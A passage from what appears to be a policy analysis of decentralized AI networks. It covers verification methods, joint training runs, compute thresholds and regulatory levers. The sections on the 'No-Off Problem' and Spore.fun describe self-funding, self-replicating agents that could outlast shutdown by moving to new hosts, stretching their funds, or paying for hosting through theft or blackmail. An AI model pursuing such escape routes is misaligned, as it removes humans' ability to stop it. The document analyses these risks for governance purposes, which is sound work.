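**TEE attestation.** A trusted execution environment (TEE) can produce a signed report, called an attestation, that contains a fingerprint of the software inside. A customer checks the signature with the chip's manufacturer and compares the fingerprint with that of the promised model. Attestation is by far the most practical method for large models. Phala, which rents out such machines and so has an interest in the result, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 processors in 2024.

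Hardware attestation is vulnerable to physical attacks. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD server chips, including keys that sign attestations. The risk is modest in a guarded data centre but greater on a permissionless network, where the machine's owner may be a stranger who profits from cheating.

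| Method | Extra cost | What has to hold | Who can read the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the work | 100% for one full repeat; about 1% if checkers sample one answer in 100 | Checkers are honest and have the same model | The supplier and the checkers |
| Challenge period | Little if nobody objects, plus a wait | At least one capable party checks in time | The supplier and any possible challenger |
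| Cryptographic proof | Hundreds of times the original work in 2024 | The mathematics and the proving software are sound | The supplier |
| TEE attestation | Under 7% in Phala's test | The chip is secure and nobody has tampered with it | Nobody outside the TEE |

Allen and colleagues complain that decentralized AI projects have mostly shown that their methods are feasible, and that they still need rigorous cost comparisons with centralized services. The figures in the table come from different models, machines and years, so they give only a rough ranking.

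### A correct answer from a dangerous model

All four methods show which program ran, but not whether its output was safe or lawful. The 40 miners behind the medical chatbot could pass every check because they are running the altered model, even though that model tells patients to stop taking their drugs. A miner who cheated by secretly running the original model, with its warnings intact, might have helped the patient.

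Allen and colleagues describe the same limit for outside data. A trusted computer can prove that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate. People rely on the report because they trust the website. Similarly, proof that a certain model ran is useful for safety only if someone competent has tested that exact version.

Once someone has tested a model, verification becomes quite valuable. A hospital could insist on an attestation that a miner used the tested model and its safety filter. The fingerprint has to cover the filter and the standing instructions as well as the model's parameters, because changing any of these can change the answers. But this protects only customers who want the safe version, since someone looking for a model without warnings would accept an attestation that the warnings had been removed.

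### Privacy and misuse monitoring

An ordinary AI company can read its customers' conversations, or scan them with software, and close the accounts of people who ask for malware. On a network of strangers' machines, the same monitoring would require letting the strangers read the conversations. A patient asking about a heart condition could reasonably object to 40 unknown miners seeing the question. Checking the miners' work by repeating it or inviting challenges would show the question to still more people.

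TEEs solve the patient's problem, but they also prevent the machine's owner from noticing abuse. io.net, for instance, advertises its confidential service as storing none of the customer's data. If a customer used it to plan a crime, a search of the supplier's machine would probably find no record of the conversation.

Monitoring can still happen before a question enters the TEE or inside it. The website operator can scan questions on their way to the miners, but customers then have to trust the operator. AkashChat, a public chatbot that runs on Akash, lets users keep their chat history on their own device or in the cloud. According to Akash's *Terms of Service* (2025), the service also handles uploaded files and voice recordings. A front end like this could hold evidence that the blockchain lacks.

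The other possibility is to run the filter inside the TEE next to the model. It could refuse or report only dangerous requests, and an attestation would let customers confirm that it does nothing else with their conversations. This is probably the best available compromise between privacy and oversight, but somebody has to decide what the filter blocks, and an anonymous supplier can leave it out.

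The io.net fakes and the July 2024 theft from Bittensor wallets are well-documented abuses of these networks, and the victims were the networks and their own users. Neither case shows how often customers use decentralized AI services to harm other people. Reports of misuse would be a poor measure of this. A centralized company can search its own logs for malware requests and publish what it finds, but on a subnet with 40 miners and a private front end, there may be nobody who can see all the conversations. A small number of reported cases could therefore mean that misuse is rare or that nobody is able to notice it.

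## Do jointly trained models and self-funding agents escape the controls that remain?

Jointly trained models and self-funding agents have not escaped the remaining controls so far. Strangers have trained sizeable language models together over the internet, but three prominent runs in 2025 and 2026 each relied on a company that could have stopped the training. Self-funding agents, programs that hold their own money and pay for their own hosting, come closer to having nobody in charge. But an agent needs income to keep running, and in Spore.fun, the most extreme experiment that Hu and Rong describe, that income apparently comes from people who buy the agents' tokens.

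Jointly trained models and self-funding agents could weaken controls that work on ordinary AI services. Training a large model normally requires a data centre whose owner a regulator can find, and cutting off a service's revenue usually makes it shrink.

### Training over slow connections

During training, computer chips process a batch of text, work out a small correction to the model's parameters and share it before starting the next batch. In a data centre they do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Home internet connections are far too slow for that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way, at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second, would take 5,000 years.

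The solution is to share corrections much less often. In a method called DiLoCo, which Google researchers published in 2023, training proceeds in rounds:

1. Every participant starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each trains its copy alone, on its own share of the text, for many steps.
3. Each sends out the total change in its copy's parameters.
4. Everyone applies the average change, so the copies match again and the next round can start.

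The researchers could leave up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In symbols, if $\theta$ stands for the parameters at the start of a round and $\Delta_r$ for the change that participant $r$ reports, the $R$ participants all move to

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \frac{\alpha}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Delta_r$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much of the average change they apply. (The minus sign appears because each participant reports its starting parameters minus its final ones.)

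Participants can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which participants exchanged changes every 30 steps and sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values. Each value sent took 14 bits, 2 for the value and 12 for its position, compared with 32 bits for each uncompressed value. This reduced every 4,096 values from 131,072 bits to 896, or about 146 times less. Participants kept the part they hadn't sent and added it to later rounds so that small changes weren't lost. Together, compression and less frequent exchanges reduced traffic by a factor of about 4,400 compared with sending every value in full after each step. In a typical round, participants trained for 20 minutes and spent 70 seconds exchanging results.

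Training this way is less efficient because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI reports that going from one participant to eight wastes about a third of the computing power, and estimates that a network of 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a data centre to get the same result.

### Distributed or decentralized?

People often use "distributed" and "decentralized" interchangeably, which hides the difference that matters most for oversight. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, propose calling a training run distributed if a central party coordinates machines in several places, and decentralized if contributors supply the machines and no central party coordinates them. By this definition, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* is about distributed training. It considers a single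 run spread over a dozen large sites thousands of kilometres apart, and a regulator could still send an order to the company running it.

According to Kryś and colleagues, a training run can be centralized because all updates pass through one server or because one organization assigns the work and monitors the machines. When they wrote in 2025, no training system had eliminated both forms of centralization.

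Even a "permissionless" training run, which anyone can contribute to, can depend completely on the company that organizes it, just as anyone can sell on an online marketplace that one company can shut down.

### INTELLECT-2 and Covenant-72B

The startup Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2 in May 2025. The model started from QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) explain in *INTELLECT-2* that contributors' machines used the model to attempt maths and programming problems, and software marked the answers. Prime Intellect's own cluster then adjusted the parameters to make correct answers more likely.

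This division of labour suits the internet because contributors don't need to exchange anything with each other. Some could use consumer graphics cards, while others had full servers of Nvidia H100 processors. Together they did about 4.5 times as much computation as the central cluster. The experiments lasted two weeks and used 285,000 problems. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors, mostly by online handle, and two of the handles seem to belong to Prime Intellect staff. Epoch AI counts more than 800 machines.

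This work barely changed the model's scores. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American maths competition, its score rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, a difference of less than one question in 30. Its score hardly changed on the 2025 edition, rose 1.7 points on a programming test, and fell 1.9 points on a test of following instructions. Kryś and colleagues cite later testing in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they don't know whether the distributed setup was the cause.

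Covenant-72B is a stronger demonstration because contributors trained all 72.7 billion parameters from scratch, on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). Covenant AI organized the run on Bittensor's subnet 3 and later left the network after quarrelling with its co-founder. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of 16.9 per round and a maximum of 20.

Each participant in the run was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. A server with eight of them costs several hundred thousand dollars, though participants could presumably rent one. A full round therefore used at least 160 data-centre processors.

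A validator decided whose changes counted. It applied a participant's change to the model and checked whether the model's predictions improved. It also checked whether the predictions improved more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. Someone who had copied another participant's work would usually fail the second check.

Lidin and colleagues compare the finished model with two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres: K2, from the open research project LLM360, and Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

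| Test (percentage correct) | Covenant-72B | K2, 65 billion parameters | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag, completing a description | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande, resolving pronouns | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
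| Training text, trillions of tokens | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |

Covenant-72B did about as well as K2 on less text, so the network wasted little of its participants' effort. Its lead on MMLU depends on a short final phase of training on better material, which raised the score from 62.5 to 67.1. A larger problem with the comparison is that Llama 2, which Covenant-72B matched in 2026, was nearly three years old by then.

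Covenant AI then trained a chat version outside the network. It scored higher than K2's chat version on a set of competition maths problems (26.3% against 19.1%) but much lower on school arithmetic problems (63.9% against 79.0%).

### How far below the legal thresholds?

Several AI laws use the amount of computation in training as a rough guide to how capable a model might be. A standard estimate multiplies the number of parameters $N$ by the number of training tokens $D$ and by six:

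$$C \approx 6ND$$

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and about four to work out the correction. For Covenant-72B, with 72.7 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion training tokens, this gives 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

| Run or threshold | Operations | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | – |
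| EU AI Act: testing and other systemic-risk duties | 10²⁵ | 21 times as many |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 208 times as many |
| Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI | about 5 × 10²⁶ | about 1,000 times as many |

(The thresholds are as Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives them, and the Grok 4 estimate comes from Epoch AI.)

The estimate can be checked against a smaller run whose organizer measured the computation. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens took 3.1 × 10²² operations. The formula gives 2.6 × 10²². The difference is probably due in part to Pluralis's software repeating some calculations to save memory. An error of that size wouldn't bring the estimate for Covenant-72B close to 10²⁵ operations.

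Some EU rules can still apply to a model below 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's guidelines treat a language model as general-purpose from about 10²³ operations, and Covenant-72B exceeds that. Covenant AI, as coordinator, would be the obvious provider. Because it released the model under an open licence, its paperwork duties would depend partly on whether token rewards count as monetization. Most of California's law would not apply to a company of Covenant AI's size, even if the model crossed that law's threshold.

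According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a threshold of this kind works only if advanced models need large clusters that somebody monitors and models below the threshold remain harmless. Jointly trained models make the first condition harder to meet. After modelling a well-funded developer who wants to avoid notice, Rahman concludes that scattered hardware could exceed both thresholds, though much less efficiently than a data centre. Better training methods make the second condition harder to meet because they keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires.

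For now, joint training adds little to what people can already download. Companies publish open-weight models far more capable than Covenant-72B, so anyone who wants a dangerous model would do better to modify one of those. Kryś and colleagues point out that this would change if companies stopped publishing their models' parameters.

People could also use joint training to alter a strong open model, as INTELLECT-2's contributors tried to do with QwQ-32B. Kryś and colleagues consider this work particularly suitable for scattered machines. INTELLECT-2's results don't show much benefit yet, but QwQ-32B had already been through extensive training of the same kind, which left less room to improve.

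### Can these runs catch up?

The most recent detailed projection is Epoch AI's, from December 2025. Since 2020, the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year, while those at the leading companies had grown fivefold a year but were still about 1,000 times larger. At those rates, the gap shrinks by a factor of four every year and would take at least five years to close. Epoch AI thinks the techniques could work at that scale but doubts that volunteers and token networks could gather enough processors this decade.

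Epoch AI compares today's decentralized training networks with two very large computing networks, Folding@home and Bitcoin. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, which is above the EU threshold but below California's. Bitcoin's equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI processors could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. On this basis, Epoch AI thinks today's training networks could grow to between 30 and 3,000 times their current size.

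A network like Bittensor looks unlikely to reach the upper end. Its entire subsidy is worth about $350 million a year at September's token price. Even if one subnet received all of it, paying for $30 billion of equipment would take more than 80 years. A much higher token price would shorten that time, as it did for Bitcoin.

Growth since 2024 also looks slower than 20-fold a year. INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's earlier model and one of the largest such runs of its time, took about 6 × 10²² operations and came out in late 2024. Covenant-72B took eight times as many about 15 months later, a growth rate of roughly fivefold a year. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but if that pace continues, joint training will grow about as fast as the leading companies' training runs and won't narrow the gap.

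| Yearly growth from Covenant-72B (March 2026) | Reaches 10²⁵ | Reaches 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | Spring 2027 | Around the end of 2027 |
| Fivefold | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |

Even on the slower path, a jointly trained model could reach the EU's threshold within a year and a half, though it would still be far behind the newest commercial models. If the training compute of commercial models grew another fivefold during 2026, as the trend implies, the largest now uses about 5,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

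The networks may also be slower than estimated. Epoch AI put the speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 1/300 of the speed of the fastest data centres. But training the model took 4.8 × 10²³ operations over about 91 days (some 6,190 rounds of about 21 minutes each), an average of only about 6 × 10¹⁶ a second. This suggests that the network delivered about a fifteenth of the estimated speed.

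Although Prime Intellect supports joint training, it trained its next large model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting, perhaps because a data centre was more convenient.

### The No-Off Problem

A company can stop training a model if it shows dangerous behaviour partway through, but in a run with no coordinator, each participant can withdraw only its own machines, and the others can carry on. Alexander Long of Pluralis Research named this the "No-Off Problem" in 2024. Hu and Rong define it as the inability to unilaterally halt a collectively trained model. Kryś and colleagues found that people in the field recognized the problem but had no clear solution.

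None of the three runs had this problem during training:

| Run | What it couldn't continue without | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | The software that invited machines and gave them work, and the cluster that updated the model | Prime Intellect |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | The validator that chose which changes to use each round | Presumably Covenant AI, which ran the subnet |
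| Pluralis-8B (2026) | The admission server and the machines holding the first and last parts of the model | Pluralis Research |

Hu and Rong cite INTELLECT-2 and Covenant-72B as examples of training "becoming fully decentralized". Their developers' papers show that anyone could offer to contribute and that contributors were scattered, but both runs still depended on identifiable organizations. In INTELLECT-2, a contributor's machine could join only after Prime Intellect's software invited it, and it lost its place if it submitted bad work. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their changes to the model through accounts at Cloudflare, an American internet company that a regulator could also have approached. The Opentensor Foundation could have frozen the blockchain used to coordinate and pay the participants.

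Pluralis-8B is the most instructive case because it comes from Long's own company, Pluralis. The company ran it from 14 May to 23 June 2026 with 330 contributed machines, mostly consumer graphics cards, which joined and left more than 600 times. Pluralis split the model into seven consecutive stages. Each machine held one stage, processed its part of the work and passed the results on, so people could help train a model too big for their own hardware. The network was 63% as efficient as a data centre.

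Contributors could join only the five middle stages. Pluralis kept the first and last stages on its own cloud machines, so it could have stopped all training by turning either off. It also ran the only machines that averaged contributors' changes. Its admission server checked each newcomer's software and issued a digital pass that expired unless the company renewed it. Avraham and colleagues say the run "was not decentralized", though they want a future version to work without a centre.

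These central parts serve practical purposes. Home connections fail, so Pluralis gave the averaging to machines that would stay online. Strangers may send corrupted updates, deliberately or not, so somebody has to decide which ones to accept. Without a coordinator, participants would have to agree on that among themselves hundreds or thousands of times, while some of them might be trying to ruin the model. Blockchains solve a similar problem for payments, which are either valid or invalid, but training updates vary in how useful they are.

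### Stopping a run and stopping a model

A coordinator can stop its own training run, but once it releases the files, it can't stop others from continuing the training. Covenant AI published the finished parameters and several earlier versions from partway through training. Anyone with enough processors could resume from one of these under a new coordinator, and a regulator would then have to find that coordinator.

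Pluralis hopes to keep the parameters private. Under its plan, each participant would hold only part of the model and be unable to extract that part from the machine, so contributors could charge for use of the model they trained together. This would create a more lasting version of Long's problem, because no participant could turn off the model for everyone.

Such a model could be easier to destroy than an ordinary open-weight model, which survives as long as one copy does. A model split into seven stages stops working if every copy of any one stage disappears. If 40 machines held each stage, a regulator would need to remove only the 40 holding one stage, rather than all 280. Backups would remove this advantage. The company's machines saved copies of Pluralis-8B's stages to cloud storage, and the company ran machines in every stage, so it could presumably have assembled the whole model.

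### Spore.fun's agents

A self-funding agent removes a different control. Someone normally pays for an AI service's computing, and a regulator can look for that person or persuade them to stop paying. Spore.fun's agents were meant to need no such backer.

Hu and Rong, who studied the project in an earlier paper, describe how it works. Each agent issues its own token and uses its funds to rent a machine with a TEE, which hides the agent's data and keys from the machine's owner. When the total market value of an agent's token passes a threshold, the agent creates offspring through a smart contract, without a person approving each one. The offspring differ randomly from their parent, for example in how often they post and the style of their instructions.

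The design resembles natural selection. Agents reproduce if they attract token buyers and run out of money if they don't. This favors agents that get attention, which may have little to do with whether they are useful or safe.

Hu and Rong conclude that cutting off funds, a traditional way to control a project, "loses purchase" when an agent pays for its own existence. It is true that no single backer can withdraw. But the agent still relies on several groups of people, and each can interrupt a different part of what it does:

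- Token buyers provide the income and can lose interest without any order from a regulator.
- The machine's owner can switch it off.
- The chip maker vouches for the TEE. It can stop vouching for a processor, though this wouldn't turn the processor off. Buyers would then have no proof that the agent was running by itself.
- An agent that posts in public needs an account somewhere, and the platform can close it.

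The agent's best defence against the machine's owner is to rent from another supplier before its current machine stops, which it could do if its keys and memory were available elsewhere. How long an ordinary service lasts also depends on whether its parts are replaced faster than they are removed, but here software does the replacing and can do it at any hour.

### Can an agent earn its keep?

Suppose an agent runs the medical chatbot from Lyon on one rented processor at $2 an hour. It needs $48 a day. With savings of $S$, daily costs of $c$ and a lower daily income of $y$, it can last

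$$\text{days} = \frac{S}{c - y}$$

A self-funding agent that pays $48 a day in rent could run for about 208 days on $10,000 with no income. If it earned $40 a day, the same savings would last 1,250 days. If it earned $48 a day, it could run indefinitely, as long as its rent and income stayed the same.

A high token price doesn't guarantee this income. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, so a billion tokens that last traded at a tenth of a cent are valued at $1 million even if only $5,000 has ever changed hands. An agent that tried to sell a large part of its holdings would push the price down. Its savings would also lose value when buyers left, unless it had exchanged them for something more stable. The issuers of some stable tokens can freeze them, which gives regulators another company to contact.

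Reproduction makes the population of agents harder to remove only if enough offspring succeed. The population grows only if the average agent creates more than one successor before its money runs out. If one agent in ten reaches the threshold for reproducing and creates three more, 100 agents leave 30 offspring, those 30 leave nine, and the line soon dies out. Each new agent also competes with the others for the same buyers.

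However, an agent can make its money last longer by running less. If it rented the processor for an hour a day, $10,000 would last more than 13 years. It could treat far fewer patients badly in that hour, but it could still do serious damage with a few acts, such as publishing stolen records.

### How much risk do these agents pose?

Marino and Juels (2025), whose argument Hu and Rong summarize, warn that combining AI agents with cryptocurrency makes the agents more independent than either technology would alone. No bank can close an agent's wallet, nobody can change some of the contracts it relies on, and no name is attached to its account. Qu and colleagues (2026) examine the remaining technical barriers to self-sufficient agents and argue that such agents would pose a different kind of governance problem from tools that a developer controls.

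The need for outside income partly limits self-funding agents. An agent that lives on token sales or customers' fees has to keep people willing to pay, and bad publicity or a warning from an exchange could ruin it. But an agent that stole cryptocurrency or blackmailed people wouldn't need anyone's goodwill, and the proceeds could pay for its hosting for years. It would still need somewhere to run, but its host might have no reason to suspect anything.

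Stealing enough money also takes more skill than issuing a token. The survey by Allen and colleagues, which Juels co-edited in August 2026, lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with crypto. It also calls for research into which of these threats are realistic, and says the combination is still at a very early stage. The danger is plausible enough to study. Spore.fun shows that software can hold keys, pay for hosting and start copies of itself, but not that an agent can survive a determined effort to stop it, which would be much more worrying.

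People can also exaggerate how independent an agent is. ElizaOS's token holders alleged that insiders controlled an agent the project had advertised as autonomous, and a hidden operator would have good reasons to tell a regulator that an agent runs itself. A TEE attestation can help test that claim by showing whether the program accepts outside commands, but it can't show whether a person is quietly buying the agent's tokens to keep it running.

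Even if an agent runs without anyone's help, somebody wrote the first generation's program and chose to start it. That person may be unable to stop the agent but could still be responsible for releasing it, much as the owner of a dangerous animal can be liable after it escapes. Hu and Rong say such an agent has no human principal to address, which goes too far for the first generation. Responsibility becomes harder to assign after several generations of random changes, particularly if a distant descendant does something the first agent couldn't have done.

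Giving the agent legal duties wouldn't solve this. Hu and Rong cite work by Douglas and colleagues (2026) on how easily machine minds can be copied, edited or run several times at once. A court that ordered an agent to stop would have to say whether the order covered one running copy, every copy of the program, or its offspring as well. The order would also work only if the copies it covered complied.

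## Which instruments remain, and what would using them cost?

Self-funding agents and ordinary subnets both depend on other people and companies, and governments can regulate most of them. The rules that are easiest to enforce apply to companies at the edge of a network, but determined users can often bypass those companies.

### Front ends, exchanges and app stores

A government can require companies to identify customers, keep records or block a service if they run a network's websites and apps or exchange its tokens for money. The sanctions on Tornado Cash drove away most of its users in this way.

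Much of the crypto industry accepts such rules if governments leave the underlying software alone. In 2022 Miles Jennings of a16z Crypto summed up the position as regulating apps, not protocols. On this view, a protocol is like the technical standard that carries email, which has no way to check whether a message is lawful, while the business running an app can make that judgement and pay a fine if it judges badly.

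The argument works well for code that nobody can change, but less well for Bittensor, where two keyholders can replace the blockchain's software and subnet owners decide what miners are paid for. Leaving the whole protocol unregulated would exempt the keyholders and subnet owners too.

American regulators have recently been relaxing the rules for apps as well. On 13 April 2026, SEC staff published a *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration Of Certain User Interfaces* (2026), which covers websites, mobile apps and wallets that help people prepare trades in crypto securities but never hold their money. Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces* (2026) explains that staff won't object to such an interface operating without broker registration if it meets 12 conditions. The interface may charge users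 for each transaction, but it can't recommend investments, execute trades or route orders.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, the SEC staff's statement isn't binding and lasts five years. Chapman, another law firm, reports that the CFTC gave similar relief to the wallet maker Phantom in March. SIFMA's *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration of CUIs* (2026), a submission from the securities industry's trade group, raised concerns about the staff's process and the statement's substance. If regulators leave protocols alone and also exempt the simplest apps, regulating apps covers less than it seems to.

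These statements don't apply to AI services, but an AI law could draw a similar line. A page that only helps a user send a question to a miner the user has chosen resembles an exempt interface. The medical chatbot's website chooses the miners and presents their answers under its own name, so it should carry more responsibility.

Regulators can also act through app stores. In January 2025 the app of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, disappeared from Italian app stores around the time Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Italians could still download DeepSeek's open-weight models and run them at home. Removing an app mainly affects people who wouldn't know how to do that, which would include most of the patients.

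Blocking also harms people who have done nothing wrong. If an exchange refuses tokens from every wallet that a subnet has paid, it punishes miners who had no idea what output the model was giving patients. Exchanges that fear a fine have good reason to block too much, and the people running a small network can't easily appeal.

### Identity checks for sellers of computing power

Governments could require anyone who rents out processors to identify customers, as banks do, and to record the size of each job. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for American cloud companies in January 2024. It would have covered foreign customers and required reports on large AI training runs. President Trump revoked one of the executive orders behind it a year later, and no final version seems to be public.

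Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on identity checks and on monitoring computing jobs was moving too slowly. They worry about "compute structuring", which means splitting a large training run among several cloud companies so that none sees the whole job. The companies might spot this by comparing how much data their customers' machines exchange and with which internet addresses. But the machines that trained INTELLECT-1 synchronized only once every 38 minutes, and an organizer could delay some exchanges to hide the pattern.

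Permissionless markets make this harder because the sellers can be individuals. Suppose 1,000 people each rent out one Nvidia H100 processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. If slow connections caused no losses, they would together reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 290 days. A rule that covered only large sellers would miss all of them, and extending it to every seller would impose bank-style duties on people with one graphics card at home.

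Putting the duty on whoever runs the marketplace would be more practical. EU tax law already requires online platforms to identify people who sell goods or rent out homes through them. Overclock Labs could do the same for suppliers in its Homenode programme, and io.net for its suppliers and customers. But suppliers can join Akash without Homenode, and on Bittensor the duty would have to fall on subnet teams, some of which are anonymous.

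Identity checks could reach many individual owners, but mostly those who use a company's programme. They would do more to help investigators after an injury than to prevent one, because a machine running a dangerous medical chatbot looks much like one running any other chatbot. Stolen records could also expose a journalist or dissident, because they would show who had rented computing power and when.

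### Export controls and controls on chips

Low-communication training lets people combine scattered processors, but it doesn't reduce the number they need. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls on AI chips to stay relevant. These controls apply to chip makers and exporters, who are far fewer and easier to find than miners. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip the rules had blocked.

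Kryś and colleagues suggest the controls also cover memory speed and the equipment that connects processors inside a server. Training spread across several sites can tolerate slow links between them but still needs fast ones within each machine. Ultra-fast memory often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced processors, and this expense also keeps many would-be participants out.

An export rule affects where a chip is sold, but a computing marketplace lets people in other countries use the chip without moving it. Wu reports that most machines on these networks are in OECD countries, most of which face few American export restrictions. A buyer in a restricted country may be able to rent one of these machines with tokens.

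Export controls would therefore do more to limit large training runs than to stop a service like the chatbot. Covenant-72B's participants used the kind of data-centre hardware these controls target, but Pluralis-8B ran mostly on consumer graphics cards, which millions of people already own.

Controls inside the chip could go further. For example, a chip could report how long it takes to exchange signals with servers in known places, which would show its maximum possible distance from them. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it was building optional software that could help customers locate their chips. Kryś and colleagues described work on chip-level mechanisms as preliminary. Even a perfect location check would not show whether a processor is being used to give medical advice.

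A remote off-switch would be more powerful and more dangerous. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that building one into chips would help hackers and hostile governments, since anyone who gained control of the switch could also turn off hospitals' computers. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips without such controls, but the security problem is real. Older chips without the switch would keep working for years.

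### Duties at launch

Most networks start with a team that writes the code and holds the keys. A law could require that team, before the public can join, to name a legal contact, test the service and keep a working way to stop it. If regulators wait until the team has given up its keys, there may be nobody left who can carry out these duties.

Securities regulators have started to design rules around this period. On 18 August 2026 the SEC proposed Regulation Crypto Assets. WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026) describes two proposed exemptions from securities registration, one for offerings of up to $5 million over four years and the other for offerings of up to $75 million. Law360's *SEC Proposes Long-Awaited Crypto Offering Exemptions* adds that a proposed safe harbor would let some projects eventually leave securities law altogether.

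Opponents of the CLARITY Act thought it was too lenient and had too few safeguards, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026) reports that the Senate vote was 49 to 50 and that Senator Cynthia Lummis was still arguing for the bill in November.

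AI regulators shouldn't copy the idea that duties end when founders give up control. When a founder can no longer change the code, investors may be safer because the founder can't use that power to rob them, but patients may be less safe because the founder can't remove a dangerous service. For AI, I think the law should require separate safety tests before a founder gives up the last emergency key. It could also require a named group to keep a narrow power, such as stopping payments to one subnet.

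Bittensor's planned handover hasn't happened, so its developers could still build in such a power. But a duty that applies only when a project sells tokens to raise money would not have covered Bittensor, which had no initial token sale. It would be better to apply the duty when a project opens its network to the public.

Anonymous founders can ignore any of these duties, and others can launch from a country that doesn't impose them. Founders who comply will pay for lawyers and tests before they have customers, which favours well-funded teams. Keyholders also have to protect any emergency key. A thief used stolen keys to rob bZx's users, and a government could order a keyholder to remove a service that embarrasses it.

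### Deposits that a cheat forfeits

A network can punish a miner without knowing its name if the miner has left a deposit. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) examines when reputation alone keeps an AI agent honest and when a deposit is also needed. In the paper, the agent can either earn a steady income under its existing name or cheat once, abandon its reputation and start again.

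In a simplified form, cheating doesn't pay if

$$g < (V - V_0) + \kappa + q\,s$$

where $g$ is the gain from cheating, $V$ is expected future income under the old name, $V_0$ is expected income after starting again, and $\kappa$ is the cost of the restart. The last term is the deposit $s$ multiplied by $q$, the chance that somebody proves the violation.

Suppose an agent can gain $5,000 by cheating. Starting again would cost it $200 and reduce its future income by $1,000, so the deposit has to offset the other $3,800. If somebody proves every violation, a deposit of just over $3,800 is enough. If somebody proves only one in ten, the deposit has to be more than $38,000.

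Honest suppliers have to lock up the same amount. If they could earn 10% a year elsewhere, a $38,000 deposit would cost them $3,800 a year, more than a fifth of what a processor earns when rented around the clock at $2 an hour. In Gatta and colleagues' model, larger deposits similarly discourage cheating but make honest work more expensive. They also point out that a good reputation can increase the temptation to cheat, since customers trust a well-rated agent with more money.

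Deciding who judges violations is harder. Software can prove a few violations on its own. For example, if an Ethereum validator signs two conflicting blocks, the signatures prove it, and the validator loses part of its stake. But deciding whether advice about a heart drug was dangerous takes medical judgement.

One option is a jury. Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, chooses jurors at random, with chances proportional to their stakes. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a juror can't improve those chances by dividing a stake among several identities. But a large stake doesn't give a juror the expertise a case may require, such as knowledge of cardiology.

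Language models could judge more cheaply, but several of them may make the same mistake. If five judges each err 10% of the time independently, a majority errs less than 1% of the time, but if all five run the same model and fail on the same cases, the majority still errs 10% of the time. Sun and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a larger panel is more reliable.

Evaluators can also take bribes. In a developers' forum thread on *ERC-8183*, a proposed payment standard, one participant suggested that evaluators put up deposits of their own. This would work only if an evaluator lost more by being corrupt than it gained, and somebody would have to judge the evaluators.

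The patient in the medical subnet would first have to prove which of the 40 miners gave the advice, and couldn't do so unless miners signed their answers. Networks already use deposits to discourage fake hardware and conflicting blocks, but none seems to take a miner's deposit when an answer harms somebody.

### Rules inside the protocol

Hu and Rong propose moving the rules into the software. They use the philosopher John Searle's distinction between rules that regulate an existing activity, such as speed limits, and rules that create one, such as the rules of chess. If a protocol rents processors only to agents with a verified identifier, an agent without one gets no processor, and nobody has to find its owner. They compare this to a barrier between lanes, which works whatever the driver knows or intends.

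Their examples are two draft standards for Ethereum. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three public registries for AI agents. One gives each agent an identity, one records customers' feedback and one records independent checks of its work. The checks are meant to become stricter as the stakes rise, from ordering pizza to medical diagnosis. The standard leaves penalties to other protocols.

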